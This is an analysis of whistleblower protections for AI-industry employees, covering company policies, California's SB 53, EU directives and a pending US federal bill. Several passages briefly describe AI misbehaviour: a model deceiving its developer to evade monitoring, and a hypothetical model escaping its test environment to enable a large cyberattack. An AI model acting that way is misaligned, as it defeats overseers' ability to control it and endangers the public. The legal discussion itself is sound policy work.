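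In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed staff to their manager, the personnel department, the legal team or the hotline. The revised version, OpenAI (2026), is much more detailed and has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which don't have to involve a breach of any law or policy. Staff may also report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first. The policy does not offer the same freedom to speak to journalists or independent research organisations, although its European appendix explains that EU law sometimes protects public disclosure.

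AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the earlier version and found that the new one addressed eight at least partly. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI still found no appeal procedure, no public reporting on how the system works, and nothing to make the company's promises legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require.

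Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous models. An employee could use it to report that Anthropic had broken those rules, but apparently not that the rules were too weak.

Google responded to the Future of Life Institute's survey *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) by pointing to its public code of conduct and saying that several internal policies covered whistleblowing. The institute is a non-profit that grades AI companies. In January 2026 AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. Transformer reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of public policy,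 from promoting her book about the company.

AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies has more than 35 signatories. Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* describes publication as the first step, after which companies would report on how well their systems work. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing, because such policies contain no trade secrets. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, says one AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he wouldn't name the company. Employees would want a company's promises published because a former employee's lawyer could then quote them in court, which the company might reasonably worry about.

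The companies have been less keen on legal duties. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did publicly support the California law that passed in 2025.

Independent grades for the companies' safety practices have been mediocre. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. It listed whistleblowing policies among the major gaps at the lower-ranked companies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic kept its C+, OpenAI fell to a C and xAI failed. These grades cover each company's whole approach to safety, so they are weak evidence of whether employees can safely complain there.

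According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A policy that protects people who report breaches of a company's safety rules is less useful if the company can remove those rules first.

### When the company judges the complaint

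Under its policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadlines for safety concerns. It says its review of a safety concern is "not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If executives knew that a model's biological safeguards had failed and decided to release it anyway, the team could close the case without anyone fixing the safeguards.

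OpenAI has a fair reason for this, since experts disagree about safety and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule them. But the channel then mostly informs the people in charge. It does little for an employee who complains that those people already know about a problem and have chosen badly, unless the team takes the matter to the board's safety committee.

Going to the board has its own risks. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying he received "an official HR warning" for sharing his security memo with the board. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for using the last internal channel that De George would have wanted him to try.

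AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, and cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up most of the retaliation cases even if internal reports were slightly safer than external ones.

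Retaliation is also hard for outsiders to recognise. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in early January 2026, around the time it published the revised policy. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination* reports that OpenAI told her the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said it had not fired her over any issue she had raised, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*.

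The timing is weak evidence for either side. Raising objections was part of Beiermeister's job, so any dismissal would have come soon after one. But a company that wanted to punish her for objecting would have reason to give a different explanation. The public has seen neither the complaint against her nor the company's investigation of it, so it can't judge who is right.

The same problem came up when OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had posted on 10 September that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI dismissed him three weeks later. The timing could mean that OpenAI punished him for the post, or that it tolerated the post and fired him for something else. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*,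 thinks the reasons OpenAI gave the three researchers look like pretexts, though he wants more people to put pressure on these companies.

OpenAI's policy would not settle which disclosures are protected, even if everyone followed it. It prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith but also lists unauthorized disclosure and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An employee who discusses a safety problem with an outside researcher on Signal could fall under both rules, and OpenAI decides which one applies.

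The promise still has some value. OpenAI has stated publicly that it does not fire people for raising concerns, so it would face consequences if someone proved otherwise. Suspicion alone has brought some political trouble. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the firings by announcing a demand for transparency from the company. But OpenAI generally keeps the details of dismissals private, which makes a broken promise very hard to prove.

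A company could make its promise more credible by letting someone it doesn't control, such as a retired judge bound to secrecy, examine the evidence behind a disputed dismissal. The judge would publish only whether a safety complaint had played a part in the dismissal, which would reveal no trade secrets. If OpenAI's account of the three firings is true, the company would gain more from such a finding than from another statement.

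## Whistleblower laws in force in California and the European Union

Courts can enforce whistleblower laws, whereas OpenAI interprets its own whistleblowing policy. Since 1 January 2026, California law has protected some AI employees who report dangers. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Both sets of rules mainly cover reports to officials, but the EU rules sometimes also protect people who go to the press.

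### What SB 53 protects

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the risks of models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

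The whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and a theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that causes harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition almost certainly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not cover an engineer who trains the same models.

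A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act's transparency rules. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The harm need not have happened yet. The attack in the earlier example of weak biological safeguards is easily large enough, but the company could argue that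 a 1% risk isn't "material", since the law sets no minimum probability.

The definition leaves out some grave dangers. Ten separate attacks that each killed 40 people would not meet the threshold. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so the law would probably not have covered an employee who reported dangers from the military use of AI that Alex Turner objected to at Google.

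These limits do not apply to a report that the company has broken the Act. A large developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee could therefore report that managers skipped a test the framework requires, even if the model was harmless. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* omits this when it describes the law as protecting employees only in cases of serious harm or extreme risk. However, the company writes the framework, and violations are hard to establish if its requirements are vague.

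The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether "Attorney General" means the state or the US Attorney General, and whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. Only the question about Congress matters much, because the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. Journalists and independent research organisations are not on the list.

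Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not adopt, enforce or enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports, and it may not retaliate against her for making one. She can tell the Attorney General that a model is dangerous even if her NDA bars her from telling a competitor how the company trains its models. The law therefore protects her in some cases that the federal trade-secret immunity might not cover.

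Her protection after she resigns is less clear, because the definition covers an "employee" and does not mention former employees. Companies usually offer exit agreements before the last day of work, so the ban on entering into such contracts should apply to them. But a company could argue that it may enforce an older NDA against a former employee, so a cautious researcher would report before she leaves.

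Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in a report. OpenAI's policy sets no deadlines for safety concerns, so the monthly update is an improvement for the employees it covers.

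Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, for example with a notice at work or a yearly letter. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes this as a duty to notify all employees. The law doesn't require that, but notifying everyone would still benefit staff.

An employee can sue a company that retaliates. If a company fires a researcher a month after her report and says she mishandled documents, she must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because the employer holds most of the evidence about its motives, which is the main difficulty in the disputed dismissals at OpenAI.

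A judge can also grant temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on the researcher's colleagues when deciding. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees. However, Luskin points out that the law doesn't specify back pay or damages and leaves arbitration agreements in force, so a company might be able to keep the dispute out of open court. The researcher may combine her claim with claims under other California laws, so the lack of specified damages is less serious than it looks.

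### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry. It forbids employers to have a rule or policy that stops an employee from giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate the problem (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). She must have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes that law's newer rules as an extension of Section 1102.5.

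Section 1102.5 is broader than SB 53 in most ways. It protects all employees, covers violations of almost any law, and lets employees report to any government agency. That includes California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under SB 53 but is not on that law's list of recipients for whistleblower reports.

But section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who warns about something dangerous and legal. SB 53 does, though only if she is a covered employee. SB 53 also helps other employees indirectly, because it created new legal duties for developers, and any employee can report a breach of them under section 1102.5. The colleague from the advertising team who comes across alarming test results can therefore tell the Attorney General that the company ignored its framework, but neither law protects her if the company followed its framework and the release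 is reckless but legal.

Unlike SB 53's own protection, Section 1102.5 has an exception that lets employers act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. An ordinary employee whose report contains a trade secret would therefore have to rely on the federal immunity, while a covered employee would also have SB 53's protection.

Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that in November California recommended new laws, including safety and security standards for AI developers. If those standards become law, any employee will be able to report a breach of them as a violation.

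### The late amendments and their defence

An earlier version of the California law protected more whistleblowers. An Assembly analysis of that version, published by the California Legislature, describes protections for "employees and contractors of large developers who report risks or noncompliance". The final law dropped the contractors and most of the employees. According to Luskin, it also leaves out consultants and external auditors, which matters because developers rely on outside specialists to test their models.

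In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a San Francisco Public Press investigation, Winshell (2025) attributes the change to concessions late in the legislative session. Winshell reports that when he asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to explain them shortly after the bill passed, Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, and that Wiener's spokesperson later declined to name the people or organisations involved. Letters in the legislature's files show that opponents had objected strongly to the earlier protections. This evidence suggests that industry pressure narrowed the law, but doesn't show who asked for which change.

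The best defence of the narrow version is that it passed. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* records votes of 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill. That veto gave Wiener a good reason to be cautious. But critics of SB 1047 complained mainly about heavy-handed mandates on developers, and protecting a contractor who reports a danger burdens developers much less than those mandates would have. It is hard to know whether Newsom would have vetoed a bill with broader protections.

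Supporters can also argue that a narrow rule is easier to enforce. The Attorney General's office has limited time, and a person who tests models is more likely to be right about a danger than a colleague who has heard a rumour. However, the definition of a covered employee will cause disputes. A judge can easily establish whether someone works for a company, but whether that person is "responsible for" managing a risk may depend on a job description that the company wrote. A law that protected all employees and required reasonable cause would screen out rumours without that problem.

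No employee is publicly known to have used SB 53. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because the law exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, and companies have little reason to announce internal complaints. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about the reports every year from 2027.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 were probably covered employees, but the law doesn't protect conversations with METR or Redwood. They would have to show that OpenAI fired them partly for a protected report, such as a warning to a manager. Mikita Balesni's internal proposal to avoid models that reason less visibly might qualify if he had reasonable cause to believe that such models posed a catastrophic risk.

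New York's frontier-AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not appear to contain whistleblower protections. However, the state's general law already protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even when the conduct is lawful. The state's Attorney General has already invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Illinois has a similar general law, and it is unclear whether its frontier-AI measure, SB 315, adds any protections for employees.

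### The European rules

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's older Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so the exact protection depends on the country. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch, who work for the Future of Life Institute and AIWI, note that every member state had adopted a law implementing the directive by July 2025. They add that in 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that several of these laws needed improvement.

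The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People who work with the providers of these models can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to send documents anonymously, and can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Legal protection began about eight months later, on 2 August 2026. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that until then, the main safeguard for most people who reported breaches of the AI Act was confidentiality. The AI Office also started enforcing the Act on that date, so it couldn't yet penalise anyone when it received earlier reports.

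The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as those who report to national authorities. Koivula and Koch still expect reports to national authorities to get the strongest protection. But under the directive's text, a researcher who prefers the AI Office, which is likely to have more expertise, shouldn't lose protection by reporting there, provided her country has put this part of the directive into its law.

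The directive protects many more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. No agreement can waive its protections. People it covers may report breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, as well as conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. If an employer harms someone who has made a report, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report contributed to the employer's decision to act against her.

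The directive, however, protects only people who report a breach of EU law. Unlike SB 53, it does not cover warnings about dangers that break no rule. The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but a researcher still has to connect the danger to one of those duties.

Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a person who follows its rules is not liable for breaching secrecy or disclosing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law covered by the directive. She could report that a model had escaped from a test, for example, but usually could not reveal how the company trained it. An authority that receives a secret may use it only to follow up on the report.

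Article 5 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), requires judges to dismiss a trade-secret claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity and acted to protect the general public interest. It also protects freedom of expression, including by the media. The whistleblower defence doesn't require the wrongdoing to be illegal or the defendant to use an official channel, but it applies only to trade-secret claims. It wouldn't stop a company from firing a researcher, or from suing her under an NDA over information that is confidential but not a trade secret.

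### A model that escapes its test environment

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer finds that a new model can break out of the sealed environment where she tests it. She believes it could do the same in normal use and carry out a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. In its framework, the company promises to fix such problems before staff use a model internally, but managers have decided to let staff use this one anyway. She considers telling a regulator while she still works there, telling her new employer at a non-profit after she leaves, or telling a journalist. For the California laws, assume she works in San Francisco, and for the European ones, assume she works in Paris and thinks the company has breached the AI Act.

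| Law | (a) Regulator | (b) New employer at a non-profit | (c) Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected, if she tells the Attorney General or a federal authority | Not protected | Not protected |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Protected as a report that the company broke its framework, but with an exception for trade secrets | Not protected | Not protected |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protected, whether she tells a national authority or the AI Office | Not protected | Protected only if official reports have failed, or in an emergency or certain other cases |
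| EU Trade Secrets Directive | Defence to a trade-secret claim, if she reveals wrongdoing to protect the public | Same defence, but harder to use if the non-profit wants the secret for its own research | Same defence, with added support from freedom of expression |

In Paris, she could go to the journalist if she had reported to an authority and it had taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. This deadline settles part of what the Right to Warn letter left open, although people can still disagree about what counts as "appropriate" action. Three months is a long time in AI, and the company might have been using the model for most of it. She wouldn't have to wait if she reasonably believed that the breach might be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little.

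Telling the non-profit in private is the least protected choice, because it is neither an official report nor a public disclosure. If she asked a colleague there to help her report to the AI Office, the directive would protect the colleague too. Where relevant, the directive also protects organisations that employ a whistleblower against retaliation, and it counts cancelling a contract as retaliation. If her old company ended a testing contract with the non-profit because of her report, the non-profit might have a claim. That would reduce one of the risks for organisations like METR, though a company could still decline to sign the next contract.

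The Paris researcher may also lack protection if the company uses the model only internally. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether a report of risks from such use would qualify. California's law is better on this point because it covers the development and internal use of a model as well as its release.

The researcher in San Francisco can't get the better parts of both systems by reporting to the AI Office in Brussels. The office might well read her report, but SB 53 would not protect her because the office is neither California's Attorney General nor a US federal authority. The federal trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures to American officials and lawyers, and it is uncertain whether section 1102.5 covers reports to a foreign agency. If her report contained a trade secret, her employer could sue her in California for sending it.

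## Bills to protect AI whistleblowers in the United States and Britain

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI employees who report a danger. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties proposed one, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect many more people than California's SB 53, but Congress had not passed it by the start of December 2026.

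Anger over OpenAI's exit agreements helped the bill find supporters. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a post by the Institute for Law & AI, also credits growing conservative distrust of big technology companies. Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, was more concerned that these companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators and independent researchers do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

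### What Grassley's bill protects

The U.S. Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, so a researcher could still report concerns after resigning. It is unclear whether SB 53 allows this. The Senate bill also extends beyond frontier developers, so a radiographer could use it to report a hospital that ignores dangerous errors by the AI it uses to read scans.

A covered person may report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security seems to fit this definition. The bill covers reports to people at the company who can deal with the problem, so it would probably have protected him when he shared the memo with the board. It wouldn't have covered the brainstorming document he sent to outside researchers.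 Companies have little reason to oppose this part of the bill, because an employee who reports weak security helps protect their secrets.

She may also report an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger doesn't have to be illegal, and it doesn't have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion of property, as it would under SB 53.

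The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal whistleblowers. In a 2010 case under that law, Chambers v. Department of the Interior, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A researcher who reports that a model's biological safeguards failed 40 tests out of 50, and that managers have approved its release anyway, has described a specific danger, but one who reports that AI may destroy humanity within a decade probably hasn't, even if she is right. A reasonable belief is enough, so a researcher keeps her protection even if an investigation proves her wrong.

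The bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. It also protects people who testify or help with an official investigation. It doesn't say the regulator has to be American, so the San Francisco researcher who wanted to write to the AI Office in Brussels could at least argue that the bill covers her. It would not protect her for talking to a journalist or to METR.

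If her company punished her for a report, she would first complain to the Department of Labor. The department would tell the company about the complaint, so she couldn't stay anonymous at that stage. If the department hadn't reached a final decision within 180 days, and she hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill takes its rules of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. Those rules divide the burden of proof between her and the company much as SB 53 does.

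Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says that the bill gives people six years to file a claim. Six years is the longest a whistleblower has to go to court, and the limit is three years from the day they learned the relevant facts if that ends sooner. But they must first complain to the department, and the aviation law allows only 90 days for that. The bill appears to adopt this deadline too, so a researcher fired in March who waited until July might be too late.

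If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. On a salary of $400,000, eighteen months out of work would bring her $1.2 million in back pay. A contract could not take these rights away or make her go to arbitration before seeking relief. SB 53 has no such rule on arbitration.

### What the bill would do about lawsuits

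Grassley's bill does not mention trade-secret suits. It forbids an employer to threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against someone because of a protected report, even after she has left. A former employee could argue that a suit meant to punish her for a report counts as harassment under the bill, and some courts have accepted similar arguments under other employment laws. The company would answer that it sued her over the secrets she disclosed.

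Grassley's bill might not protect a researcher who reveals a trade secret to report a danger that no law forbids, because the bill protects only a "lawful act". Suppose she describes a secret model design to the Attorney General because she thinks the design makes the model impossible to monitor. The immunity in federal trade-secret law applies only when someone reports a suspected violation of law. The bill calls the failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation", but it doesn't make that failure illegal. The company could therefore argue that the immunity doesn't apply, so her disclosure was unlawful and the bill doesn't protect it. A court might well reject this argument, since it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could settle the matter now by extending the trade-secret immunity to every report that the bill protects.

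The position on NDAs is slightly better. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the bill makes a company's NDAs unenforceable against a whistleblower. The bill's wording is less direct. It says that no contract may waive the rights the bill creates. An NDA couldn't remove a whistleblower's protection against retaliation, but it would remain valid for everything else she knows.

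The bill would not limit non-competes. An engineer who leaves quietly for a competitor has reported nothing, so her old employer isn't retaliating when it enforces her non-compete. Separate bills in Congress would limit non-competes, which would make it easier for her to change jobs but would not protect anything she disclosed.

### The bill's path through Congress

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, then chaired by Bill Cassidy. In June 2025, Senator Grassley's office announced that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode, had written to Cassidy in support. They argued that insiders' disclosures had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California with a graduate degree in AI, co-sponsored a matching bill in the House.

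A year later the bill was still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential and passes every year. Legislators often attach proposals to it to get around a slow committee, although most amendments that senators file don't make it into the final law. Grassley's original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them.

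In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote. A single senator can stop it by objecting, so a failed attempt is weak evidence of how the other 99 would have voted. Legal 500 reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November and doesn't name an objector.

The defence bill was therefore still the quickest route. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers were still arguing on 1 December over what to add to it, mostly restrictions on selling AI chips to China. If the final text leaves out the whistleblower amendment and the protections don't pass another way before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their whistleblower bill. Democrats will then control both chambers and Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship, but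 half of the whistleblower bill's original sponsors are Democrats.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a rival 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, with its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the three texts. They say all three, to varying degrees, accept reasonable belief as grounds for a report, protect both internal and external reports, and keep disputes out of forced arbitration.

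Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would require companies that train the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. These duties would matter to whistleblowers whatever the act says about retaliation, because breaking them would violate federal law and Grassley's bill would let any employee report the violation. The same would be true of any duties Congress took from Anthropic's draft bill.

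But the Great American AI Act would also have overridden state laws on how companies build models, for three years unless Congress extended the override. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is unclear whether SB 53's ban on retaliation would have survived. If it hadn't, and Congress hadn't enacted an equivalent, safety researchers in California would have less protection than they have now.

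Leaving the state laws in place creates a different problem, because Grassley's bill counts only breaches of federal law as violations. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave employees who report breaches of state AI law unprotected. For example, a researcher who reports that her company skipped a test required by its own safety framework has reported a breach of SB 53, but the federal bill would protect her only if she also reasonably believed that the company had ignored a substantial and specific danger.

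Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues say that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. That version would be safer for whistleblowers in California if Congress treats SB 53's protections as stronger than the federal ones.

### People the bill would miss

Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's bill but want Congress to fill three gaps. They are advocates, since Koch founded AIWI, but their criticisms mostly follow from the bill's text.

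Sayidali and colleagues mainly criticize the bill for helping people only after they have spoken. A researcher who is still deciding whether to call a regulator may believe her NDA forbids it, and the bill doesn't stop the company from letting her think so. They cite a March 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that. The experiments on non-competes suggest the same. Sayidali and colleagues want a rule like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes the agreement itself a violation.

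This is their most useful proposal, because it would change what people sign. To enforce it, Congress would have to give some agency the power to demand AI companies' contracts and fine the companies for unlawful terms. The SEC can investigate a contract on its own initiative, but Grassley's bill only lets the Department of Labor decide complaints from people who have already suffered retaliation.

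The bill also excludes people who work without pay. Companies rely on outsiders to test their models for weaknesses by attacking them, and some of these testers are unpaid academics. If one of them reports a danger, the company can suspend her account or sue her for breaking its terms of service. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms can be a fair reason to end someone's access, but worry that companies will use it as a pretext after an inconvenient finding. The bill may not protect even a paid evaluator if her salary comes from a non-profit, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for her work. For example, OpenAI could end METR's access to its models without affecting the pay of anyone at METR.

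A rule to protect outsiders would be harder to write than one for employees. A ban on firing whistleblowers wouldn't help people who don't work for the company, and the company has good reasons to close the accounts of people who attack its models without permission. A narrower rule might cover testers the company invited, and forbid it to withdraw their access for going to a regulator.

It is unclear whether the bill covers equity. It bans discrimination in the "terms and conditions" of employment and post-employment, which a judge could read as including shares. But a judge might also decide that units in a private company are too hard to value. This matters because the equity can be worth more than the salary. The researcher in the earlier example would get $1.2 million in doubled back pay, which wouldn't make up for $2 million in cancelled units. Sayidali and colleagues say that Congress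 could fix this by adding one sentence that explicitly lists taking back equity as a form of retaliation.

The sentence would be worth adding, but it would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, whose case introduces the argument. OpenAI threatened to take away his equity units because he wouldn't sign a contract. He hadn't yet reported anything to the government, so the threat wasn't retaliation for a report. Only a ban on the contract itself would have covered his case.

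### The case against the bill

Employers can fairly complain that the protections would overlap. If a company in San Francisco fired a safety researcher over a report, she might have claims under SB 53, California's general whistleblower law and the federal bill, each with its own procedure. A frontier developer could easily afford the legal fees, but Grassley's bill has no minimum size, so it would also apply to a start-up with six employees. Congress could reasonably exempt the smallest firms from some of the procedure. The overlap is limited, though, because in most states an engineer who reports a danger from AI that breaks no law has no clear protection.

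Companies also worry about their secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that California's law protects whistleblowers too little, but acknowledges that legislators have to weigh disclosure against companies' legitimate interest in trade secrets. Under Grassley's bill, an employee could take a report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and some of their offices are less careful than others. It would be sensible to ask the employee to include technical details in such a report only if they are needed to explain the danger, and to give the rest to an agency with secure systems.

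The hardest problem is that an employee may report a danger to protect his own job. Suppose an engineer expects to be dismissed in a month because his work is poor, and he sends the Attorney General a report about a real but minor weakness in a model. When the company dismisses him, it may have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the report. A company with good records of his performance can do that, but it might prefer to pay him a settlement. If an employee files a frivolous or bad-faith complaint, the aviation law allows the Department of Labor to make him pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, which wouldn't deter many AI engineers.

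The reasonable-belief requirement limits this abuse, since an invented danger wouldn't qualify and a trivial one isn't "substantial". It also rightly protects honest mistakes, because a researcher often can't tell whether she is right until someone with more access investigates. If the law protected only correct reports, she would risk her career on an investigation she doesn't control.

In *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast about the bill, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says he sees no hidden benefit to industry in the bill and that the strongest criticism of it would be that it doesn't go far enough. That seems right about the reports the bill covers, but he was answering a suspicion that it favors companies and not responding to the objection that it burdens them too much.

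### Rewards and a whistleblower office

Some researchers want the government to do more than forbid retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a central office for the AI industry that would receive and investigate reports, and reward and protect the people who make them. To find out what whistleblowers need, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower charity. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent one and a half to three hours on most of them, recording 58 details of each from interviews and news reports.

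At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Three more may have, but information is missing, so the share is between 57% and 67%. At least six lost their jobs unjustly and four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half but helped at least five.

These figures don't give the risk for a typical employee. Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only famous people whose reports succeeded. Retaliation makes a better news story, so people who suffered it are probably more likely to become famous. Someone whose manager quietly fixed the problem wouldn't be on either list. The sample is also so small that, even among similar famous cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

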